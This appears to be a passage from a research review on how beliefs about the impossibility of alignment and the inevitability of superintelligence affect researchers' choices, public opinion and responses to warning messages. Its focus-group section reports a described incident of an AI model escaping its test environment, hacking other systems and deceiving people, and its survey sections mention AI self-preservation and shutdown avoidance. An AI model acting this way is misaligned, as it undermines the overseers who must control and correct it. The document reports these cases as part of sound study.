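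None of these four people called alignment impossible, and all of them thought that what people did next could still change the outcome. Their beliefs about the machines were too similar to explain why they acted differently. Each seems to have asked where he personally could have some influence, and they reached different answers. Carlsmith (2025) gives a fifth answer in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent years at a large philanthropic funder investigating hypotheses he sums up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and then joined Anthropic to help design its model's character.

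### Savings, college and leaving safety work

The clearest reports of people changing their private plans come from the summer of 2025. Soares told The Atlantic that he did not put money into a retirement account, because "I just don't expect the world to be around." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the magazine that he expected everything to be automated by the time he could use retirement savings, if people were still around.

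Neither man had given up. Soares was about to publish a book demanding a worldwide halt, and Hendrycks runs an organisation that works to reduce the risk. So a person can stop saving for retirement and still work hard to prevent a catastrophe. Hendrycks's answer also shows that not saving is weak evidence of despair, since someone who expects AI to make everybody rich might do the same.

How much less a worried person should save for retirement depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is before then. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount to their wellbeing. Under that assumption, suppose someone who was sure of reaching retirement would save half of what they earn. If they weight their later years by the chance s that those years will happen, they should save a share of s/(1 + s) instead. With a 10% chance of catastrophe before retirement,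 s is 0.9 and the share falls from 50% to about 47%. With a 90% chance, it falls to about 9%. Pessimism like Hubinger's therefore justifies saving only slightly less, and only pessimism like MIRI's justifies something close to what Soares does.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and takes the danger of extinction very seriously, advised readers not to live as though it were certain. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he told them to keep saving most of what they otherwise would, and to have children if they wanted them. One reason is that the world may well continue, and people would then have to live with the consequences of what they had neglected. He also thinks that abandoning normal life for a good time works for a few weeks or months and then feels empty.

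Forbes reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she was concerned that she "might not be alive to graduate". She took a job as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned. According to the same report, his brother, roommate and girlfriend had also taken leave, and all three were working at OpenAI. Similar expectations about how soon AGI would arrive led Kaufman to a safety group and the other three to one of the companies racing to build it.

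These students gave up a degree, but only to start work sooner. Fear of losing out can make people hurry just as fear of dying can. Someone who expects AI to take most jobs within a few years may see college as a waste of their last years to earn a salary. To tell which fear led a student to leave, one would need to know what they believed about alignment as well as how soon they expected AGI.

Accounts of people leaving safety work altogether are rarer. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned and wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. He said he might study poetry. This comes closer to disengagement than anything Coxon or Benton did. But Sharma did not say that alignment was impossible, and he wrote as much about living by his own values as about AI.

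Claims about mental health have even less evidence behind them. In the 2021 discussion, the post's author called belief in one's own impending doom terrible for mental health. Another participant replied that they had put the chance of AI doom above 50% for several years and felt fine. They thought people who believe death is final, most of whom live quite happily, were a better comparison than cancer patients, who also have to endure pain. Both may be right about themselves, but their accounts don't show how Yudkowsky's posts affected other readers.

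### People who left no record

People who lose hope and start a campaign want others to know about it, while those who leave for a job in advertising usually have no reason to announce it and may not want to discourage former colleagues. If 100 researchers concluded that alignment was hopeless, and ten campaigned for a ban while the other 90 quietly left, nearly everyone in the public record would be a campaigner, and it would look as though the belief made people more active.

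The reports about students have the same flaw. Blair and Kaufman both went to organisations that work on AI, where a journalist interested in the subject would look. A student who stopped attending classes and stayed at home would be much harder to find. Newspapers also prefer striking cases, so the existing reports cannot show how common any of this is. Economists who studied fear of nuclear war used a better method. They measured how much large numbers of people saved.

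A similar study could show whether the most pessimistic newcomers to alignment research are the most likely to leave. Several programmes train them and have records of who took part, including those who later left the field without explaining why. The programmes could ask participants at the start how likely they think success is, then find out five years later what they are doing.

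## Surveys of AI researchers and the public

Surveys reach people who never resign in public or post on forums, so they give some idea of how common a belief is. But most survey questions about AI measure only how worried people are. Someone can be worried because they think nobody can align superintelligence, that AI companies are careless, or that AI will take their job. Pollsters have learned much less about the impossibility and inevitability beliefs, and almost nothing about what people do because of them.

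### Whether experts think they can turn AI off

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that covered control more directly than most. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives four of the statements, the share of all respondents who agreed with each, and the average rating in each line of work.

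| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

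Safety researchers rejected the first statement almost unanimously. But their averages are all multiples of one seventh, so the group probably had only seven people. Most of them had attended the same fellowship in Cambridge, and that fellowship also funded the survey. The three groups differ surprisingly little on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but they disagree much more about whether people could still turn it off and how much anyone should worry.

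The first statement comes closest to the belief that alignment is impossible, but it does not measure that belief. Anyone who thinks an off switch will sometimes fail can disagree with it. Yampolskiy would disagree, and so might an optimist who expects alignment to work so well that nobody will need the switch.

Respondents who were familiar with safety research were less likely to agree that we can always turn AI off. About 23% of respondents knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well. It means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew the term agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some experts dismiss the danger because they have not read the arguments. Field may be right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. The group was also small, and 15% of it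 is only about four people.

Other results make the effect of familiarity look modest. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying in operation) had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. Field also gave respondents randomly chosen short readings and found no clear change in their views, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years in a field might do.

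Field's most useful result for predicting what people build is that respondents who said AGI should never be built rated the off-switch statement 1.8 on average, while those who wanted it soon rated it 3.4. This fits the decision model, in which people who doubt that anyone can control AI have less reason to want it. It also fits the prediction that people who want AI sooner will mostly expect it to be safe enough.

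However, Field asked respondents what they wanted and didn't ask what they were doing. An academic who hopes that nobody ever builds AGI can still publish work that brings it closer.

### What one round of questions can show about cause

Field's survey is cross-sectional, meaning that each person answered only once. Such a survey can show that two things go together, but seldom which came first. If safety researchers really are much more doubtful about the off switch than other experts, their doubts may have led them into safety work, or they may have taken the job for other reasons and picked up the doubts from colleagues. Some earlier influence, such as an anxious temperament or a persuasive friend, may also have led to both.

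Rationalisation produces the same pattern. An engineer who enjoys building powerful AI has a motive to believe that such AI will always have a working off switch. Researchers would have to survey students before and after they chose a career to find out whether the belief came first.

Even experienced researchers use causal language about survey data. Rutgers University researchers surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* quotes one of them, Ognyanova, as saying that using AI "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". Using AI may have this effect, or confident people may be quicker to try new tools.

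Surveys of a profession also tend to miss people who have left it. The largest survey of AI researchers that Field cites, published in 2024 by Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, covered thousands of authors. Roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Unlike the off-switch statement, this measures p(doom), and 10% is far from near-certainty.

The result shows that many people publish AI research while believing it could end very badly. It can't show how many others quit the field for that reason, because people who stopped publishing years ago probably didn't receive the questionnaire.

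### Alignment researchers who expected to fall short

The best survey of alignment researchers has the same problem and is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, questioned about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money or careers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

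According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, alignment researchers generally did not think current work was on track to solve alignment before somebody built AGI. This is close to the weaker form of the impossibility belief, that alignment will not be solved in time, although a field that is off track may still recover.

More than 60% of the researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development." The decision model predicts that people who think time is too short will support both research and a slowdown, and as a group these researchers supported both.

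When AE Studio asked the researchers to predict their colleagues' answers, they underestimated how many expected significant progress on alignment before AGI. A researcher can expect such progress and still expect alignment to remain unsolved when AGI arrives. Underestimating colleagues' optimism could matter for newcomers, who may give up sooner if they assume that everyone else in the field has privately lost hope.

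AE Studio's survey included only researchers with current grant funding, so it can't show whether pessimism makes people leave the field. One hint that it might is that the roughly 18% of researchers who led or helped to lead an alignment organisation included a cluster of people who were extremely optimistic by temperament. They agreed with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist", which are not about AI. Perhaps optimists are more willing to start organisations, or pessimists leave before being promoted. Leaders may also get used to sounding cheerful in front of staff and donors.

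AE Studio also looked for links between temperament and views about research. The best predictor of support for a slowdown was how much a person valued individual liberty. Two researchers who are equally pessimistic about alignment might therefore disagree about a pause because of their views about government.

Researchers who were less patient about money were slightly keener on theoretical work. AE Studio suggests this is because people who care less about the future feel less urgency. But the correlation was only 0.19, and AE Studio made so many comparisons that a few would look this strong by chance.

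The effective altruists in the survey worked on causes other than alignment, even though most rated AI risk as a promising cause. They rated global health and animal welfare higher.

### How worried the public is

In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation and the chief executives' call for a slowdown, several pollsters asked Americans about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A person could be very concerned and still expect engineers to solve the problem, so these figures don't show how many people believe alignment is impossible.

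Many respondents may not be thinking about misaligned AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone in the first group may believe that AI will do exactly what its users intend, and worry that some users intend harm.

An Associated Press poll with NORC, a research organisation, came closer to the subject of control. NORC questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Most of them presumably think the government could help with this, but people can also call a goal important while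 doubting that anyone will reach it.

The events of September seem to have changed opinions about the speed of AI progress very little. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% already held that view in February. The comparison is rough, because Pew also recorded 16% as "not sure". In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. People may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about speed or daily life.

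Polls also differ on which age group worries most. Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from an advocacy group that polled 1,007 likely voters in June, found the opposite, with concern rising from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 or older. The two polls used different questions and samples, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure for "concern".

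### Stopping, slowing and the choice of answers

The share of people who say they want to stop AI depends heavily on what other answers a poll offers. When Quinnipiac gave four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, reporting a poll published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

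In October, by contrast, more than half of voters polled by the firm Bryson Gillette opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Some of the difference may arise because "superintelligent" sounds more alarming than "powerful". But people often choose a middle course when offered one. When AIPI asked about data centres, support for banning local ones fell from 57% to 38% if voters could choose standards instead.

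Many people who oppose superintelligence in polls might accept it if somebody first showed that it was safe, so majority opposition does not show that a majority believes alignment is impossible. MIRI would accept superintelligence on similar terms, but Yampolskiy would not.

### Whether frightened people want rules or give up

Fear of AI does not usually lead to resignation, since most worried people still support rules. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Even if all of the 14% who did not support the standards were concerned about survival, at least 59% of Americans were both concerned and in favour, which is about 81% of everyone who was concerned (59/73).

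By the same calculation, at least two thirds of concerned respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop. This doesn't show that concern made them want it, because the share of other respondents who wanted it could be anywhere from about 15% to 100%.

In June 2023 the polling company Forsa telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 or over for the German federal government. About 70% agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which answers help to predict which others, with a table of probabilities for each link.

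Among people who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI, 48% thought the EU's planned AI rules were not strict enough, compared with 14% of those who somewhat disagreed. But support for having legal requirements at all hardly varied with fear. It was about 91% among the most fearful and 88% among the least fearful, based on combining the study's tables.

Cremaschi and colleagues express the contrast more dramatically, reporting that fear of uncontrollable AI explains 87.7% of the variance in opinions of the EU rules but 0.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements. The 87.7% figure probably describes variation in the model's predictions, which is much smaller than the variation among individual people. Their formula divides the variation between groups by the total variation, and applying it to their own table gives only about 9% for whether people called the rules too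 weak.

The study is still good evidence against widespread resignation, since people who thought nothing could be done would have little reason to ask for stricter rules. It is weak evidence that fear creates support for regulation, because nearly everyone wanted some legal requirements and fear could have raised that support only slightly. About 77% of respondents also had not heard of the EU rules, so their opinions of those rules may mostly reflect a general mood.

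Of the people who thought the rules too weak, 60% strongly feared uncontrollable AI, compared with 29% of those who found the rules appropriate. The arrows in a Bayesian network do not settle whether fear makes the rules look weak or weak rules make people afraid, because the same answers can often fit arrows pointing either way.

### Little confidence in government

People can want rules for AI without expecting them to work. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, almost the same share as in 2023. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party to handle AI.

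If registered voters resemble the adults in Quinnipiac's poll, at least 49% of Americans both support safety standards and doubt that the government can regulate AI properly (63% + 86% − 100%). Low confidence in government has therefore not stopped people from telling pollsters that they want rules. It might still stop them from acting, because writing to a senator takes more effort than answering a poll.

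Three people interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders responded differently to AI. One of them, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned killer robots and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", adding that AI was "going to evolve". His comments are the closest thing to fatalism in the polls, though he was also talking about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, also expected AI to keep progressing by itself once it had started, but she said the speed didn't bother her. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, rejected the argument that the United States has to build AI because China is, and said "we need to try to do something". Theusch and Opp both seem to hold something like the inevitability belief, but only Theusch sounds resigned. Three interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest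 that inevitability feels hopeless mainly to people who expect a bad result.

### Expecting superhuman AI while wanting it restricted

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) provides the closest measure of the belief that superhuman AI is inevitable. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published the results. Of the respondents, 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, 23% expected technical obstacles or the government to prevent it, and the rest were unsure.

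Bryson Gillette calls respondents' expectation of superhuman AI "perceived inevitability", which goes too far, because people can expect something to happen and still think it could be prevented. Respondents had also read that several companies intended to build superhuman AI, which may have made it seem more likely. To measure belief in inevitability, the pollsters would have had to ask whether governments could prevent superhuman AI if they seriously tried.

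Nearly three quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. At least 40% of all adults must therefore have both expected superhuman AI and supported heavy regulation, or about three in five of those who expected it. Most people who expected superhuman AI evidently did not think restrictions were pointless.

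Some respondents must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause. They could rate each policy separately, so their answers are better evidence of caution than of a preference for a particular plan.

Bryson Gillette came close to asking people whether they believe alignment is impossible. It asked whether "AI systems becoming impossible to control" was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said it was, but respondents could consider this a good reason without expecting it to happen. Another question was a little more informative. About 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and roughly another third would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. The second group leaves open the possibility of control, while the first may include both people who think control is impossible and people who would object to superhuman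 AI even if it could be controlled.

People who knew more about AI were more likely to expect superhuman AI and more cautious about it. Among those with high scores on a test of what AI can already do, 77% expected it and 72% wanted it banned or delayed until it was safe. Among those with low scores, the figures were 54% and 49%. Part of this pattern comes from the test itself, which counted "AI can already deceive humans" and "AI can already act to avoid being shut down" as correct answers, so people who saw AI as dangerous tended to score higher.

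The survey is also one of the few to link people's views to their work. Among people who said they worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of technology workers generally. They may have chosen AI because they were already optimistic about it, or they may be optimistic because their income depends on it. The 52% figure is uncertain because a survey of the general public includes few AI workers.

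### The combination that pollsters have not measured

None of these surveys measured the impossibility belief, the inevitability belief and a person's actions together. Pollsters could do so with three questions:

1. Could people ever make superintelligent AI reliably do what they intend: yes, soon enough; yes, but too late; or never?
2. If the leading governments tried to prevent anyone from building it, could they succeed?
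3. In the past year, have you given money, contacted a politician, changed jobs or changed your savings because of AI?

The decision model predicts that people who answer "never" to the first question and "yes" to the second are the most likely to campaign, and that those who answer "never" and "no" are the most likely to do nothing. A poll that measures only fear puts both groups in the same category.

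An ordinary poll would include too few people who think superintelligence can be neither aligned nor stopped to compare them with others. Suppose 10% of the public think nobody can ever align superintelligence, and 30% of those also think nobody can stop it. A poll of 2,000 people would then include only 60 who hold both beliefs, and the margin of error for that group would be about 13 percentage points. Reducing it to 4 points would take about 600 such people, which would mean polling 20,000.

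It would be cheaper to start with groups in which these beliefs are common, such as the forum readers AE Studio recruited.

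## Experiments on alarming and hopeful messages

Surveys can't easily show what a belief causes, because people don't come to hold it at random. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to read different messages, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the message probably caused the difference. Several teams have tried this with warnings about AI, and two psychological theories suggest what they should find.

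### When fear leads to action

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, wanted to explain why frightening health messages work in some studies and backfire in others. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), she proposed the extended parallel process model, in which people who receive a warning make two judgements in order:

1. How serious is the threat, and how likely is it to affect me? Someone who thinks it minor or remote ignores the message.
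2. Would anything reduce the threat (response efficacy), and could I do it (self-efficacy)?

Frightened people try to control the danger if they see something useful they can do. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or deciding that the threat is exaggerated. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who feel unable to stop texting at the wheel and persuade themselves that they can text safely. Researchers still dispute how well fear works, but *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites three meta-analyses in support of telling people how to deal with a threat.

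Witte's model, like the decision model, predicts that people will give up mainly when they hold both the impossibility and inevitability beliefs, because someone who holds only one of them still has something useful to do.

In the decision model, people who give up stop working but still expect a catastrophe. In Witte's model, they may stop expecting one, because denial eases their fear. They would then tell a pollster they weren't worried, so a researcher looking for despair would miss them.

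### When people make peace with an outcome

Psychologists also use "rationalisation" to mean seeing something more favourably because one is stuck with it. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) found that this depends on whether the outcome seems certain. They told 76 students that lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits. Others read that it would lower them if officials voted to do so, which was likely.

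Students who thought the change was certain liked it more than students who read neither, and those who thought it was only likely liked it less. The standardised effects were 0.26 and −0.18, and the second fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among frequent drivers the effects were about 0.4 in each direction, while infrequent drivers hardly reacted. These estimates are rough because each group had only about 25 students.

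A second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. People who thought the ban was certain said that being able to use a phone while driving mattered less to them, while those who read that there was a small chance officials would reject the ban said that it mattered more. Neither reaction appeared when the ban was in India, so participants were not simply inferring that a ban nobody could stop must be a good idea.

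Laurin later looked for the same effect in real events. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that she surveyed 29 San Franciscans the day before a ban on plastic water bottles and 50 the week after, and that the second group liked the ban more. This is weak evidence because the groups were small and contained different people. She also surveyed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's first inauguration and found that they were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about him as more negative.

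Her study of an Ontario smoking ban shows how people may do this. Smokers who answered a follow-up survey after the ban began remembered smoking less in the places where it was now banned than they had first reported, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. Those who answered just before the ban began did not change their accounts.

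If people react to AI in the same way, Mechanize's claim that full automation is bound to happen might make readers warm to automation, while a forecast that it is 95% likely might make them fight it. But Laurin and colleagues suspect that some changes are too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, and give the hypothetical example of a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages. Human extinction seems at least as hard to accept, so the theory is more plausible when applied to AI taking people's jobs.

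### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment Johanna Roniger ran for a master's degree at Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

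The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most and the hopeful one the least. About 9% of those who read the fearful article rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". The fearful article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

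All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it slightly more than the others, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Its readers thought regulation would work better and found the article more credible, which may explain why it did so well while frightening people less. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people a little more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks in the next six months.

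Witte's model explains the results on regulation fairly well. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, and so did people who thought it would work. In a later comment, Roniger mentions that Republicans saw more risk than others but supported regulation less, as one would expect of people who are frightened but distrust the proposed remedy.

On the whole, readers of the fearful article took the risk more seriously and wanted more done about it, though some may have defended themselves against fear by finding the article less credible. The article did not produce the denial that Witte's model predicts when people see no way out, but it also didn't tell readers that nothing would help, and the survey then offered them two remedies.

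Roniger used only one article for each tone, and a commenter pointed out that the articles may have differed in some other way that mattered. She also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. She assigned the articles at random but could not do the same with fear, hope or trust in regulation, so the evidence about why the articles worked is weaker than the evidence that they worked.

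### Closer deadlines and alarming headlines

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more when the danger seems closer. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three warnings that "transformative AI" would cause job losses (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, 2025). The warnings gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060.

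Earlier dates did not generally make people more worried about losing their jobs. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, the warnings raised concern about unemployment but did not detectably change policy preferences.

Only the 2060 warning significantly raised worry by itself, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that warning more believable. They ran the survey in March 2024, less than two years before 2026.

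If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between any two groups, which is smaller than what psychologists usually call a small effect. So an earlier date probably has no large effect on the average person, though it could still affect hopeful and hopeless people in opposite ways.

Witte's model could explain almost any result here. A closer deadline makes a threat more pressing but leaves less time to prevent it, so it might prompt people to act or make them defensive. Laurin's research fits Menon and Zhang's results less well. It implies that an expert forecast, which is likely but not certain to come true, should have made people keener to limit automation. But Laurin's participants reacted only to changes that would affect them, and many of Menon and Zhang's may have thought their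 own jobs were safe.

According to Neuroscience News, 10,800 people in three larger experiments read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that they worried more about present harms than about a catastrophe. Headlines about a catastrophe still made people more concerned about one, but no less concerned about present harms. Because a headline has little room for a remedy, this is some evidence that alarm alone does not usually backfire.

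### Comparing extinction with other dangers

Campaigners have also tested whether extinction is the right danger to talk about. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and chose the most and least compelling.

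Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and existential risk came last. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues say existential risk did poorly because people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate an AI takeover to their own lives. Avoiding reminders of death resembles the defensive reaction in Witte's model, but the experiment measured none of these explanations. People may simply have found extinction less believable than unemployment.

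The method also shows only which messages people prefer, and a winning message might move far fewer people to act than a losing one. The team's focus groups give some reason for caution about messages on jobs, because participants cared about losing theirs but rarely connected this to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a better test in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum essay by a technology founder, reports scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction. More than a quarter of all participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, but because that figure combines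 all the groups, it does not show that reading about any particular harm made people sign.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This fits poorly with Witte's model, which gives fear the central role, and with Roniger's results, in which both fear and hope were associated with stronger intentions to learn and talk about the risks. Perhaps people get angry when they think somebody could have chosen differently. If so, a person who believed superintelligence was inevitable would have less reason to be angry with the companies building it, and might be less likely to sign a petition against them.

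### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin of the physics department and another 13 taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

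The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This is weak evidence that experts become less worried, because two people who were equally likely to move up or down would both move down a quarter of the time.

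Soares measured the effect of his own talk, without a control group. The audience had chosen to attend, and about half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison. Some attendees may have felt they ought to sound more worried after hearing him. Nobody checked whether the change lasted.

The survey asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so their answers show how dangerous they thought an unrestrained race would be, not whether they thought anyone could stop it. But the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%, so the talk does not seem to have left them resigned.

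In an earlier pilot study, Wilson found much larger effects from about three minutes of educational material. Some 79% of participants said they had become more concerned, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson asked participants how their own views had changed, which can encourage answers meant to please the researcher. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares compared each person's answers before and after, and only 33% moved upwards after more than an hour.

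### Focus groups before and after a real incident

The research company Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were "dial tests", in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message while they listen. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name Engagious' client. The client probably favoured regulation, since the company calls the script praising AI the "opposition" script. The summary also omits the number of participants and the effect sizes.

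In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script instead described how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Engagious says this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made catastrophe seem plausible to people who had dismissed it as fearmongering.

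Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. So the incident may not account for all of the improvement. Still, most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified by it.

The script followed Witte's advice by ending with specific remedies, including safety tests, a "kill switch" and export controls on chips. In the first round, participants supported six such policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The national polls also found support for rules among people who were not worried.

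Some participants doubted the remedies. A liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that China would carry on if the United States restrained itself, which is close to the inevitability belief. Most of them responded by wanting a stronger remedy, a binding international agreement, though based on Witte's model one might have expected more of them to lose interest.

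### What the experiments leave untested

None of these studies found that frightening messages made people less concerned about AI on average. Some people may have become defensive, but denial does not seem to be the usual response to a warning that leaves room for action. It is much less clear how people respond to a warning that leaves no room for action. Roniger's hopeful article came closest to varying whether the problem looked solvable, but it also changed the tone, and none of her articles called alignment impossible.

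Witte's model and Laurin's experiments also imply different predictions about people who think superintelligence is almost certain but could still be stopped. In Witte's model, every loss of hope makes action less attractive, whereas people in Laurin's experiments resisted more when they had even a small chance of escape and accepted their situation only when they had none. None of the AI experiments compared "almost certain" with "certain", so they cannot settle the disagreement.

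Opinions are also a poor guide to behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that frightening messages often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study adding a fear appeal made no difference. Apart from Social Change Lab's petition, the AI studies did not measure behaviour either.

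Almost all the participants were members of the public, who can vote or sign a petition but will never decide whether to start an AI company. Experts may be harder to persuade, since the short readings that Field gave AI researchers had no clear effect. There are probably too few founders for researchers to ever run a proper experiment on them.

### An experiment on hopelessness

A better experiment would vary the two beliefs separately. Everyone would read the same description of the danger. Half would then read experts who think alignment can succeed in time, and half would read experts who think it never can. Within each half, some would learn that governments could prevent superintelligence, and others that somebody will certainly build it. The passages should be equally long, calm and credible. The three theories make different predictions about the four groups:

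| What people read | Decision model | Witte's model | Rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment can work, AI can be stopped | Support research and a ban | Act | No special warmth towards AI |
| Alignment cannot work, AI can be stopped | Support a ban | Act, mainly for a ban | No special warmth towards AI |
| Alignment can work, AI is certain | Support research or try to build first | Act, mainly for research | Warm to AI |
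| Alignment cannot work, AI is certain | Give up | Deny or avoid the danger | Warm to AI, unless it seems too terrible |

A fifth group could read that alignment cannot work and that somebody will almost certainly build superintelligence. If Laurin is right, this group should resist AI more than people who read that superintelligence is certain to be built. Researchers should ask participants both how likely they think a catastrophe is and how they feel about AI, because denial would lower their estimates of the risk, while rationalisation would mainly improve their feelings about AI.

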